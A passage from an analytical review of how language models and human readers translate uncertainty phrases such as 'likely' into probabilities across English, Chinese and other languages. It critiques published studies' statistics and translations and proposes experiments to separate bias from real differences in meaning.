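On all three phrases, ERNIE's median lies between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the two GPT models come from the same company and both learned mainly from English. If the language of the training text were the main cause of the differences, the GPT medians would probably be closer to each other than to ERNIE's. The pattern looks more like a difference in how close each model's numbers come to 0 or 100, with GPT-3.5 the most moderate and GPT-4 the most extreme.

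The preprint singles out only these three phrases, and the other 14 could look different. The figures for "we believe" in GPT-4 are also inconsistent. The reported count is 131, close to the 112.5 expected if neither model tended to give higher numbers. With 15 answers on each side and medians 5 points apart, that count couldn't produce the reported p-value of 0.01, whatever the pattern of ties. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, so the 5-point gap deserves little weight.

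ERNIE also differs from the GPT models in much more than its training language. Baidu built it differently and fine-tuned it on different feedback, and any of this could affect the numbers. GPT-3.5 can answer in Chinese, but it may not distinguish phrases such as 可能 and 很可能 as finely as it does their English equivalents.

Petridis and colleagues offer a rough check of the reverse case, since they gave English prompts to a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-14B. Of the models they tested, Qwen-14B and Llama 3 8B, from the American company Meta, gave numbers that rose furthest above people's. Both models are small, so a model's size or quality may explain its unusual numbers better than the country it comes from.

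Isolating the effect of training text would require comparing models that differ only in that text. No published experiment appears to have done this for uncertainty words.

### The missing Chinese readers

Tang and colleagues had no Chinese survey with which to compare the Chinese answers. They judged ERNIE against the Illinois survey, whose respondents had put numbers on the English phrases. The gap they measured is the sum of two others:

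ERNIE − American students = (ERNIE − Chinese readers) + (Chinese readers − American students).

The first term on the right is the model's error, and the second is a real difference between languages. The experiment measured only their sum. Suppose that Chinese readers put the Chinese phrase for "likely" at 60, while the students put "likely" at 70. A model that answers 60 in Chinese is exactly right, but comparing it with the students gives an error of 10 points. If the model answers 70, the comparison gives no error, even though the model has used the English number for the Chinese phrase.

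The two terms can also cancel out, so the low KL divergence between ERNIE and the students on 16 phrases is not good evidence that ERNIE gives these phrases the same probabilities as Chinese speakers do. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates may not represent the wider population, but the language of the survey is a more basic problem for this comparison.

Only data from Chinese readers can show whether the GPT models' shifts, such as the 10-point drop for "highly likely", match how people understand the words. There is some reason to think a drop is right, because *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* found that people gave lower values to the Mandarin versions of "likely", "probable" and "probably" than to the English words. It found no significant difference between languages for "almost certain". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 19 points on that phrase in Chinese, so at least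 one of them probably gives it the wrong value.

### What models write in other languages

Most other research on models and uncertainty in several languages looks at which uncertainty words a model uses in its own answers. The Chinese experiment tests how models interpret those words. A model could overuse confident words in Mandarin and still assign each one exactly the number a Mandarin speaker would.

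The largest production study that includes Mandarin is Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou's *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Every prompt included ten solved examples, five expressing certainty and five expressing uncertainty, all supplied by speakers of the language. The models had to answer in the same style. Three people per language rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, and classifiers trained on these ratings labelled the Llama models' answers.

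GPT-4o used strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure it is", in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German answers and 42% of its English answers. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, such as "I think". Rathi and colleagues note that this broadly matches linguists' findings that people hedge more in Japanese and use more strong expressions in German and Mandarin. The mix of examples in the prompts can't explain the differences alone, because every language had equal numbers of certain and uncertain expressions.

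The Mandarin figure is less secure than the others. Different people rated each language, so the comparison assumes that Mandarin and English speakers draw the line between "moderate" and "strong" in the same place. The Mandarin raters also agreed with each other the least of the five groups, with a kappa of 0.26 compared with 0.45 for English (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Rathi and colleagues suspect this is because Mandarin has very few weak expressions, and raters mostly disagree about the boundary between moderate and strong. They also collected GPT-4o's Mandarin answers about five months after the rest.

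When GPT-4o used a strong expression, its answer was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English. Part of this difference comes from its overall accuracy on these questions, which was about 76% in Mandarin and 81% in English. It would therefore make more confident mistakes in Mandarin even if it chose its words the same way in both languages.

These error rates do yield a kind of number for uncertainty words, though it is a different kind from a reading. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* calculates such numbers for English expressions by looking at how often a model's answers are right when it uses them. The method gives each expression a value c between 0 and 1 and adds up a penalty over all the answers: −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an expression appears alone in n answers, of which k are correct, the total penalty is

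−k · log c − (n − k) · log(1 − c),

which is smallest when c = k/n. The best value is thus simply the share of answers with that expression that are correct. (The full method also pulls expressions with similar meanings towards each other, because rare ones appear in too few answers for a reliable estimate.)

By this logic, GPT-4o's strong expressions correspond to about 89% in English and 82% in Mandarin. Someone deciding how far to trust the model should use the lower number in Mandarin. But if asked what such an expression means, the model might well answer 95% in both languages, because the 82% reflects mistakes it does not detect. A reading and a production value can therefore differ by many points even when the model understands the word.

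How people use a phrase could still affect how a model should interpret it. Suppose the true chance of an event is either 80% or 98%, equally often, and English writers use a strong phrase only for the 98% cases while Chinese writers use its counterpart for both. The correct interpretation is then 98% in English and 89% in Chinese. Such a habit would lower a model's Chinese numbers for strong phrases, which is the direction the GPT models moved on "highly likely". Figures on how often Chinese writers use strong phrases can't establish whether they have this habit.

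Rathi and colleagues also tested how people respond to such expressions. They showed bilingual participants the opening words of a model's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Each participant did this in English and in one other language, with 45 participants per language pair. People relied on answers with strong expressions 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% of the time in English. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, even though GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese.

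A Japanese hedge may signal less doubt than its English translation, and if so, a model should give it a higher number. But the same participants also relied more on strong expressions in Japanese, which a difference in the meaning of hedges wouldn't explain. They may have trusted the model more in Japanese for some other reason. A decision to rely on an answer also can't be converted into a percentage for the word, because it is a yes-or-no choice that depends on how much trouble it is to look something up.

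This part of the study left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak expressions in that language for a comparison. So it can't show whether Mandarin readers take GPT-4o's frequent strong expressions at face value or discount them because they are used to seeing them.

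## How people in different languages and cultures read uncertainty words

The GPT models gave "highly likely" a lower number in Chinese than in English, which is an error only if Chinese readers don't do the same. Researchers have collected such numbers from readers in many languages, usually because an organisation wanted a text to mean the same thing everywhere. Examples include the international accounting standards and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

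### The climate panel's scale in 17 languages

The IPCC assigns a range of probabilities to each uncertainty word in its reports. "Likely" means above 66% and "very likely" above 90%, while "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Every report includes a table of these ranges, and the authors have to follow it.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published a large test of this scale in 2014. They surveyed 25 samples of people in 17 languages and obtained almost 11,000 valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Respondents read eight sentences from IPCC reports that used the four expressions above. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability, plus the lowest and highest values they thought it was meant to convey.

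In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This is partly because all four ranges extend to either 0 or 100%, so an estimate outside the range can only be too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Ordinary disagreement between people would therefore pull the averages towards 50% in any language.

The survey also tested whether printing the numerical range beside the words would help. One group read the sentences as the IPCC prints them and could consult the table. The other group saw the range beside the words every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers agreed with the IPCC's ranges significantly more often, separated the four expressions more clearly and covered narrower ranges. The pattern was much the same in all samples. Smithson said in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* that this helped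 but didn't cure the problem.

Printing the ranges also made the answers more similar across languages. This shows that numbers translate well, but not that the words had become equivalent, since someone who sees "greater than 90%" can answer 95 without thinking about the word.

Verma, Howgego and Padma collected reactions from two IPCC authors. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, said the panel would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the current descriptions, because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected to them. That is a weak defence, because policymakers who each had a different number in mind for "likely" would have had nothing to object to, just as Kent's colleagues had all agreed to "serious possibility".

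Budescu also wanted the IPCC to change the ranges themselves. He and other colleagues had calculated the ranges that best fit the numbers Americans in the same survey gave the four expressions in everyday use. These ranges covered about 40% of the British and Australian estimates, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Even the fitted ranges missed most of the estimates because no single range can cover people who disagree this much.

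All three countries are English-speaking, so the test doesn't show that the new ranges would work elsewhere. For example, Budescu suggests a range of 60% to 85% for "likely", but Chinese readers of the IPCC's scale typically put its word for "likely" at 50%.

### British and Chinese readers

That figure comes from Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation*, who gave the IPCC's seven uncertainty expressions to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese province of Shandong. The Chinese students read the expressions as worded in the IPCC's 2007 report in Chinese. In both countries, participants gave the number that each expression would imply if an expert used it to describe a future event. The expressions did not appear in sentences about climate, which could have brought participants' own opinions into their answers.

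The researchers then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park, London, and 105 in a park in Jinan, China. The table shows their Chinese medians for the top of the scale.

| IPCC expression | Intended meaning | Chinese expression | Median, Chinese students | Median, Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 几乎确定 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 很可能 | 70 | 70 |
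| Likely | Above 66% | 可能 | 50 | 50 |

British readers also gave less extreme numbers than the IPCC intended, but Chinese readers' numbers were even closer to 50. Excluding "about as likely as not", British students' answers were on average 32 points away from 50, and Chinese students' answers were 20 points away. Among people surveyed in parks, the averages were 24 points for the British and 19 for the Chinese.

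The evidence for the smaller gap in the parks is also weaker. When Harris and colleagues controlled for age, gender and education, the gap was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.085). It became clearly significant again when they left out "very unlikely", which the British visitors had put closer to the middle than the Chinese visitors.

### What the translator chose

Translation explains much of this. The IPCC's Chinese report rendered "unlikely" as 不可能, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put its probability at zero. Harris and colleagues call the translation an error and used 不大可能 in their comparisons instead.

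They kept the report's Chinese versions of "very unlikely" (很不可能) and "exceptionally unlikely" (几乎不可能, "almost impossible"). Both contain 不可能, the word for "impossible", which may be why the Chinese park visitors gave both expressions more extreme numbers than the British visitors did, against the general pattern. Confusion among the British readers may also have contributed. One of them, thinking aloud, said "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

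The choice of 可能 for "likely" had the opposite effect, because the word can also mean "possible". Harris and colleagues cite a study by Lau and Ranyard (1999), whose Chinese participants used 可能 for probabilities anywhere from 20% to 95%. English speakers use "possible" almost as broadly. Ulmer and colleagues report that it ranged from 17% to 89% in earlier studies, with an average of 42%. A Chinese median of 50 for 可能 is much less surprising when the word is compared with "possible" instead of "likely".

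The next expression up, 很可能, had a median of 70 in both Chinese samples, the same as the University of Illinois students' median for "likely" and "probable". If the IPCC's translator had used 很可能 for "likely", a comparison with the American students would have shown no difference. But the translator used it for "very likely", and its median is at least 20 points below what the IPCC means by that term.

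Some English expressions lie between the two. Willems and colleagues, in *Variability in Interpretation of Dutch Probability Phrases*, cite a 1967 experiment by Lichtenstein and Newman in which "quite likely" averaged 79%. Any of these is a defensible translation of 很可能, and the measured difference between English and Chinese would range from 0 to 9 points or more depending on the choice.

Translation explains the differences at the top of the scale less well. 几乎确定 closely matches "almost certain", but the Chinese medians were 8.5 and 15 points below the Illinois students' 95. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, the later study of five languages, found no significant difference between languages for "almost certain". The surveys used different people and questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open whether Chinese readers are more cautious about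 near-certainty.

The Chinese students also disagreed more among themselves. The middle half of their answers to an expression covered 26 points on average, compared with 13 for the British students, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.053). Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven expressions in the order the IPCC intends, compared with 37% of the British students. The translation again partly explains this, because giving two neighbouring expressions the same number counted as a failure to order them correctly. The report's Chinese for "about as likely as not" is 或许可能, roughly "perhaps possible", and it had the same median as 可能.

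Harris and colleagues say they can't distinguish a cultural difference from a poor translation. They suspect that a better translation would be hard to find, because Lau and Ranyard's Chinese participants came up with fewer uncertainty words than the English speakers.

### A coarser scale of uncertainty

According to older research, people from different cultures also differ in how they think about uncertainty, not only in how they interpret the words for it. Wright and Phillips (1980), in *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking*, compared people raised in Britain with people raised in Asian cultures. The Asian groups generally distinguished fewer degrees of uncertainty. Someone who thinks this way might treat most matters as certain, impossible or unknown, rather than distinguish 60% from 80%. The difference between the British and Asian groups was larger than any associated with religion,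 occupation or sex.

If this is right, a reader's language or culture should affect how they read uncertainty words more than their profession or gender does. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns how people think about uncertain situations, and because it is about the people answering, not the speakers whose words they interpret.

*Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* found evidence against the idea that people grade uncertainty coarsely because their language has few words for it. The paper combined earlier work in Hong Kong and Britain with new samples from Indonesia and Malaysia. The number of probability expressions in Indonesian did not predict how finely people graded uncertainty. Malay participants could tell English probability words apart along a meaningful scale, but still gave less finely graded answers than the British when they dealt with uncertain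 situations themselves.

In *Chinese and English probabilistic thinking and risk taking in gambling*, Lau and Ranyard (2005) found a similar difference among 120 Chinese and English gamblers and non-gamblers. The Chinese participants showed less probabilistic thinking on a questionnaire and made riskier choices in an imaginary horse race.

People with a coarse view of uncertainty don't necessarily give numbers near 50. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Types on Probability Expression and Probability Judgment*, a series of studies of Chinese participants, the less westernised groups tended to give more extreme and less probabilistic answers, whereas Harris and colleagues' Chinese readers tended towards the middle. The difference may come from the tasks. Someone judging an uncertain situation can settle on yes or no, but someone who has to put a number on a vague word may well choose 50 if they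 have no clear sense of its strength. If so, the low Chinese numbers for words like "likely" partly reflect doubt about what the word means rather than a firm belief that it means 50%.

According to Ulmer and colleagues, speakers tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer to get it in numbers. Researchers know this mismatch from English, and the same Chinese studies suggest that it is even greater in Chinese culture. This makes printed ranges attractive there, at least to readers.

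### Accountants reading in a second language

Harris and colleagues had British people read English and Chinese people read Chinese, so any difference between the groups could come from either the language or the readers. Separating the two requires some people to read a language that isn't their own.

International accounting standards tell accountants to treat an item differently depending on whether a gain or loss is "probable" or "remote", and many accountants outside the English-speaking world work with both the English text and an official translation. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, the working paper behind their 2003 article, Doupnik and Richter asked American accountants and one group of German-speaking accountants to put numbers on the English expressions, and a second group of German speakers to put numbers on the official German translations.

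The two groups who read English saw identical words, so translation can't explain a difference between them. Doupnik and Richter attribute it to "language-culture", the combination of a reader's native language and culture. The two German-speaking groups share a culture but read different texts, so the researchers attribute any difference between them to translation.

In Doupnik and Richter's study, 109 German speakers read the text in German and 62 read it in English. When German speakers and Americans read the same English text, the numbers they gave differed significantly for nine of 16 expressions. The German speakers usually gave lower numbers, except that they rated "remote" higher than the Americans did and "assurance" much higher.

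Translation significantly changed the numbers given to four expressions, the two strongest and the two weakest. Each German version received a more extreme number than the English original. For example, German speakers put *so gut wie sicher*, the translation of "virtually certain", at 92% on average, and *sehr zweifelhaft*, the translation of "seriously in question", at 13%.

*Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* concludes in its abstract that the language-culture effect is "more pervasive" than the translation effect. The counts of nine expressions for language-culture and four for translation seem to support this, but they depend on the test. A more sensitive test compared the answers each person gave in the two languages, using the 31 German speakers who had answered consistently in both. It found significant differences for eight pairs of expressions, again with the German version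 always more extreme. These pairs cover seven English expressions, because "probable" has two German translations. Seven is close to the nine found for language-culture, and that effect can't be tested the same way because a person can't answer as both an American and a German.

There is a further problem, because the design has three possible causes and only two independent comparisons:

- Americans reading English and German speakers reading English differ in how they use the words, but also in whether English is their native language.
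- German speakers reading German and German speakers reading English differ in the text, but also in whether they are reading their native language.

The third gap, between Americans reading English and German speakers reading German, is just the sum of these two. Reading in a second language could therefore contribute to both effects that Doupnik and Richter report. Researchers call a change in judgement caused by working in a second language a foreign-language effect.

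German speakers gave "virtually certain" a significantly lower number than its German translation, *so gut wie sicher*. Their average for the German expression did not differ significantly from the American average for the English one. German speakers also allowed a wider range for the English expression than for the German one, while the Americans' range for the English expression matched the German speakers' range for the German one. It is simpler to suppose that both groups understand the expression alike in their own language, and that German speakers are less sure what it means in English, than that a cultural difference and a translation difference happen to cancel out.

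"Assurance" is harder to explain by caution, since German speakers rated it higher than Americans did. Its official German translation is *Gewissheit*, which means "certainty" and averaged 97%. A German-speaking accountant who reads "assurance" may think of *Gewissheit* and give a number for that. This is plausible because few of the German speakers were unfamiliar with the international standards, whereas most of the Americans were.

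Fewer German accountants returned the questionnaire when it contained English expressions. If those who returned it had better English than their colleagues, the study understates the foreign-language effect. A fourth group, Americans reading the German text, would provide the missing comparison, provided that working in a second language affects Americans and Germans in the same way.

Doupnik and Richter also compared Germans, Austrians and Swiss who all read German, and found almost no differences. They conclude that nationality alone doesn't matter. However, the study included only eight Austrians, so it could have detected only large differences involving them, and the three countries are culturally close.

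In *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, Salleh, Gardner and colleagues applied the same approach to Chinese speakers. They gave ten expressions from the accounting standards, in context, to native Chinese and native English speakers studying accounting at British universities. Both groups read the expressions in English, so translation can't affect the comparison, and their training is similar. But as with the German accountants, any difference between the groups could come from culture or from reading in a second language.

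A foreign-language effect doesn't explain how the GPT models differ from ERNIE on Chinese prompts. It would make both GPT models' numbers more moderate than ERNIE's, but only GPT-3.5's were more moderate on the three phrases with detailed figures.

### How the differences compare with disagreement among individuals

A difference between languages matters less to a listener if people who share a language disagree even more. Of the three sources of difference, an inexact translation can cause the most misunderstanding. The choice between 可能 and 很可能 changed the Chinese median by 20 points, while the middle half of answers spanned 13 points among the British students and 26 among the Chinese students. Translating "unlikely" as 不可能 changed its meaning to "impossible".

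It is unknown how much culture alone changes the way people read equivalent words. The gap between British and Chinese readers gives a rough idea of the combined effect of culture and translation. Harris and colleagues' test statistics correspond to a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations among students and 0.33 among park visitors. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen British reader's numbers would be further from 50 than a randomly chosen Chinese reader's about 73% of the time among students and 59% among park visitors.

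When the researchers combined both studies and allowed for gender, age and student status, country accounted for only about 4% of the remaining variation in how far people's numbers were from 50. Almost all of the rest was disagreement among people in the same country. So although averages differ between countries, knowing that a reader is Chinese does little to help predict that reader's numbers.

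The American accountants also disagreed considerably with each other. The standard deviation of their answers ranged from 10 to 24 points, depending on the expression, and averaged 14 for expressions above 50%. If the German speakers varied as much, a translation effect would have had to reach about 4 points to be significant with groups of 109 and 62 people, so the expressions for which Doupnik and Richter found no significant effect could still differ by a few points.

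The foreign-language effect is the hardest to estimate, because it is mixed with differences in the text even when the same people's answers are compared. For "virtually certain", where it seems to be the only effect, the difference between the two German-speaking groups was statistically significant, which suggests an effect of at least 4 or 5 points.

Separate surveys in the same language also disagree. Doupnik and Richter note that the average for "probable" ranged from 70% to 77% across seven earlier studies, and for "likely" from 67% to 75%. "Remote" averaged 9.4% and 12.3% in two earlier American accounting studies and 16.4% in theirs. The American accountants' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 98%, compared with about 85% in psychological studies. Their average for "likely" was 71%, so their average for "unlikely" must have been about 27%, while the Illinois students'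 median was 20%.

Two surveys of Americans who read the same English word can differ by 7 or 8 points. So a gap of that size between an English number from one survey and a Chinese number from another is not evidence of a difference between the languages.

### People and models side by side

The following table compares English-Chinese differences in people with those Tang and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human results come from Harris and colleagues unless the table names another study. "No figure" means the preprint by Tang and colleagues gives no detailed English-Chinese difference for the phrase.

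| English phrase | Chinese phrase people read | People: Chinese compared with English | Models: Chinese compared with English | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 很可能 (for "very likely") | Lower; Chinese median 70 | 10 points lower in both | Direction agrees, size uncertain |
| Likely | 可能 | Lower; Chinese median 50. Also lower in *Probablement* | No figure | Not possible |
| Probable, probably | Mandarin versions in *Probablement* | Lower | No figure | Not possible |
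| Almost certain | 几乎确定 (for "virtually certain") | Lower; Chinese medians 80 and 86.5. No significant difference in *Probablement* | No figure | Not possible, and the human studies differ |
| Unlikely | 不大可能 | Closer to 50 | No figure | Not possible |
| Very good chance | No valid match | No data | 15 points lower in GPT-3.5, 10 in GPT-4 | Not possible |
| We doubt | No valid match | No data | 65 points higher in GPT-3.5, 40 in GPT-4 | Not possible |

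Only "highly likely" can be compared between people and models, and only loosely. People read "very likely" while the models read "highly likely", and Tang and colleagues' preprint doesn't list the Chinese phrase the models received. The tasks also differed, since people were asked what number an expert's words implied, while the models were asked for their own opinion of 15 everyday statements.

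The models' 10-point drop is about what one would expect from people, judging by the average differences across the six IPCC expressions. Chinese students' answers were 12 points closer to 50 than British students' answers, and the difference in the park samples was 5 points. But Harris and colleagues found the largest differences at the top of the scale, so the human drop for "very likely" could be well above these averages. If so, the models' drop is in the right direction but too small.

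A single agreement in direction is also weak evidence, since it would happen by chance half the time. If the models were given 很可能, the agreement may only reflect the strength of that translation, not how Chinese speakers express uncertainty in general.

For "likely", "probable" and "probably", the evidence on people is better than the evidence on models. Two studies of people found a difference in the same direction for "likely", although one of them used the ambiguous 可能. Tang and colleagues describe the differences between their English and Chinese prompts as mostly minor, which might suggest that the models' numbers for these words stayed too high in Chinese. This is only a suspicion, because the medians and the Chinese words the models were given are unknown.

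For "almost certain", GPT-4's Chinese answer is 19 points higher than GPT-3.5's, and this gap can at least be compared with the human medians. If GPT-4 matched the Chinese students' median of 86.5, GPT-3.5 would be at 67.5. If GPT-3.5 matched the Jinan park visitors' median of 80, GPT-4 would be at 99. This comparison assumes that the models' prompts used 几乎确定 or an equally strong phrase.

The largest figures in the table, those for "we doubt", have no human counterpart, and the ambiguous Chinese verb probably accounts for them.

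## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most of the numbers on how gender and language change a model's answers come from Tang and colleagues, who collected one answer to each of 10 or 15 sentences per condition. Reanalyzing those answers would settle some of the doubts about them. The other doubts require new data, above all on how Chinese speakers, or men and women, use the same words.

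### What ten or fifteen answers can show

At temperature zero, the models' answers varied only with the sentence, while answers in the Illinois survey varied from person to person. A p-value from comparing the two sets of answers is therefore hard to interpret.

A temperature of zero can also exaggerate or hide a shift. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of answering 70 and a 49% chance of answering 80 when the pronoun is "he", and the reverse when it is "she". At temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer, so the number jumps from 70 to 80 even though the average answers, 74.9 and 75.1, are almost the same. If, on the other hand, the chance of answering 80 rises from 10% to 40%, the average goes up by 3 points but the temperature-zero answer stays at 70. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples,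 lowering it triples the variation between questions, which repeating the questions can't remove.

A single answer can cause the empty-bin problem in KL divergence. Suppose a model answers 75 to all ten "she" sentences, but answers 75 to nine "he" sentences and 80 to the tenth. With "she" as P and "he" as Q, the divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. With the two swapped, the divergence includes the term 0.1 · log(0.1/0), which is infinite unless the empty "she" bin for 80 is assigned a small probability.

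| Share put in the empty bin | Resulting divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 |
| 0.0000000001 | 1.98 |

The two sets differ by 5 points in one answer out of ten. Depending on how empty bins are handled, this trivial difference can give a divergence much smaller than the 0.90 in the earlier invented example, where the medians were 10 points apart, or twice as large. Tang and colleagues' preprint gives no rule for empty bins.

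The Wasserstein distance doesn't have this problem. It is the average distance the answers would have to move to turn one set into the other, which here is 0.5 points. Belém and colleagues used it to measure the effect of an irrelevant change to the prompt. When they changed which of the solved examples were true, the answers moved by about 0.9 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for GPT-4 and 2.3 to 3.2 for GPT-3.5. A shift between speakers needs to be clearly larger than these movements to be interesting.

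The choice of statistical test also affects the results. When Tang and colleagues switched to the Brunner-Munzel test for the journal version, they found a different number of words on which each model differed significantly from the Illinois respondents.

| Model and prompt language | Mann-Whitney, words out of 17 | Brunner-Munzel, words out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4, English | 12 | 13 |
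| ERNIE-4.0, Chinese | 12 | 10 |

The increase for the GPT models is what we would expect if their answers are less spread out than people's. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 12 points and a model's have one of 4. With 123 people and 15 sentences, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A test that assumes equal spreads estimates the spread mostly from the larger group, which gives a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it misses some real differences. Mann-Whitney compares ranks instead of averages but errs in the same direction. ERNIE's decrease could mean that its answers to a few words were more spread out than people's, though this is a guess.

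The change also affects how the models compare. In the preprint, ERNIE and GPT-4 disagreed with the American students equally often, but in the journal version ERNIE answering in Chinese disagrees with them less often than GPT-4 answering in English. These counts are fragile because a very small change can move a word across the significance threshold if it was already close, which is another reason to report the median differences.

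### Inferring a number from a model's choices

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, inferred the numbers models give to uncertainty words from the models' choices, without asking for numbers. They offered models a choice between a numerical chance of winning $100, such as 35%, and a worded one, such as "likely to win $100". The numerical chance ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points, and each model made each choice 256 times. As the numerical chance rises, a model should switch from the worded option to the numerical one. The word's number is the numerical chance at which the model would choose each option half the time.

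The researchers found this point by drawing a straight line between the two nearest results. If a model takes the stated option in 64 of 256 trials at 65% and in 192 at 75%, the line reaches 128 at 70%, so the word's number is 70. The table gives their results for five of the 14 expressions, with the human values they took from Belém and colleagues.

| | Almost certain | Highly likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
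|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.8 | 67.9 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 67.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 | 55.0 | 42.4 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5 | 95.1 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 97.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 97.2 | 61.3 | 45.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

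Wang and colleagues describe these values as broadly in line with people's and consistently ordered across models. That description is generous, because all seven models put "likely" at least 15 points below the human value, and Qwen2.5-7B put it below "unlikely". The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a value under 5 means that the model usually chose a 5% chance of the prize over a chance described with the word. Gemini's value for "possible" was under 5, but Gemini probably doesn't take the word to mean a chance of less than 5%.

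Models may avoid vague odds, as people often do (ambiguity aversion). They may also favour the first option, which in the prompt template was the stated chance. Either tendency would lower the number for every word, so the method is a poor way to find out what "likely" means to a model.

Having the model choose between a speaker's "likely" and a stated chance could work better for comparing speakers, since a general dislike of vague odds would affect Maria's "likely" and Mark's alike and mostly cancel out. It could also reveal differences that direct questions miss. A model that answers 75 for both speakers may be rounding, which would hide a difference of 2 or 3 points. Given a choice against a stated 75%, the same model might pick Mark's "likely" in 60% of trials and Maria's in 45%. This only works if the model's choices vary near the switching point. If they flip abruptly between 65% and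 75%, the estimate is 70 wherever in that range the switch occurs, so the stated chances would have to be closer together.

A more serious problem is that the bet pays out if the event happens, whatever the speaker meant. A lower value for Maria might show only that the model treats her as less reliable. A variant of Schuster and Degen's gumball task would largely avoid this problem. Maria looks at the machine, so she knows the chance of a blue gumball, and describes it as "likely". The model then chooses between a bet on that machine and a stated chance.

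Naming a speaker also makes the worded option longer, and the method has already failed with long expressions. When Wang and colleagues first tried whole clauses, Qwen2.5-7B chose a 15% chance of a prize over one that was "extremely certain". With another clause, it switched several times between favoring the worded option and favoring the numeric one, so its choices didn't give the clause a single number. The researchers then replaced these clauses with shorter expressions. For now, choices are better as a check on direct questions than as a replacement for them.

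### A more decisive experiment

A stronger experiment could use sentences such as "Maria, a knee surgeon, believes it is likely that Mr Lee will walk without a stick by June." Replacing "Maria" with "Mark" changes the speaker's gender, replacing "knee surgeon" with "florist" changes the speaker's expertise, and replacing "Mr" with "Ms" changes the gender of the person being discussed. Combining these changes gives eight versions of each sentence. Comparing them would show, for example, whether a gap between female and male speakers disappears when both are experts. The professions should include some that people associate with men, such as bridge engineering, and some they associate with women, such as midwifery. Each gender also needs several names, to average out the names' other associations.

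The model would answer three questions about each sentence, in separate queries: what percentage the speaker had in mind, how probable the event is given what the speaker said, and how probable it would be if nobody had said anything. The last answer would show whether the model already assigns Mr Lee and Ms Lee different chances of recovery. Because of the prior-knowledge effect, the statements should also be ones for which the model has only a weak prior, so one of Tang and colleagues' longer templates, about whether the moon landing was a hoax, would be a bad choice.

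For the Chinese version, two translators would independently choose an expression for each English word, and other translators who hadn't seen the English would translate the expressions back. This should catch errors such as a verb that turns "we doubt" into "we suspect". But Chinese may have no exact equivalent of "likely", so the experiment should include two or three Chinese expressions for each English word. The instructions and number format would have to match in both languages. Some prompts could also put the Chinese sentence inside English instructions, or the English sentence inside Chinese instructions, to test whether the uncertainty word or the language around it changes the answer.

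Native speakers of each language would read the same sentences and answer the same questions. A second group, including men and women, experts and laypeople, would see events with known chances and choose words to describe how likely they are. The second group is needed because the readers may share the model's biases.

Several current models from different companies, including at least one trained mainly on Chinese text, would answer each prompt ten times. Petridis and colleagues left the temperature at each company's default because most people who use a chatbot can't change it. That makes sense here too, but the defaults differ, so the spread of one model's answers isn't directly comparable with another's.

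*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes safeguards, adapted from earlier work by Kaplan, that would suit this experiment. One is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference between them must be noise. Kaplan also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. In this experiment, a positive control could be a speaker who says she uses "likely" only when the chance is above 90%. If the model's number doesn't rise for her, the experiment can't detect subtler differences either. The researchers would also decide in advance how small a shift has to be to count as no shift.

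### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about this experiment.

| Comparison | Learned bias | Real difference in meaning | Flaw of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences and reworded questions | Shift remains | Shift remains | Shift shrinks, disappears or reverses |
| Words people choose for a known chance | No difference that would justify the shift | Difference that matches the shift in direction and size | No connection with the shift |
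| Female and male experts in different professions | Gap follows stereotypes about the profession | Gap follows how the experts use the words | No stable pattern |
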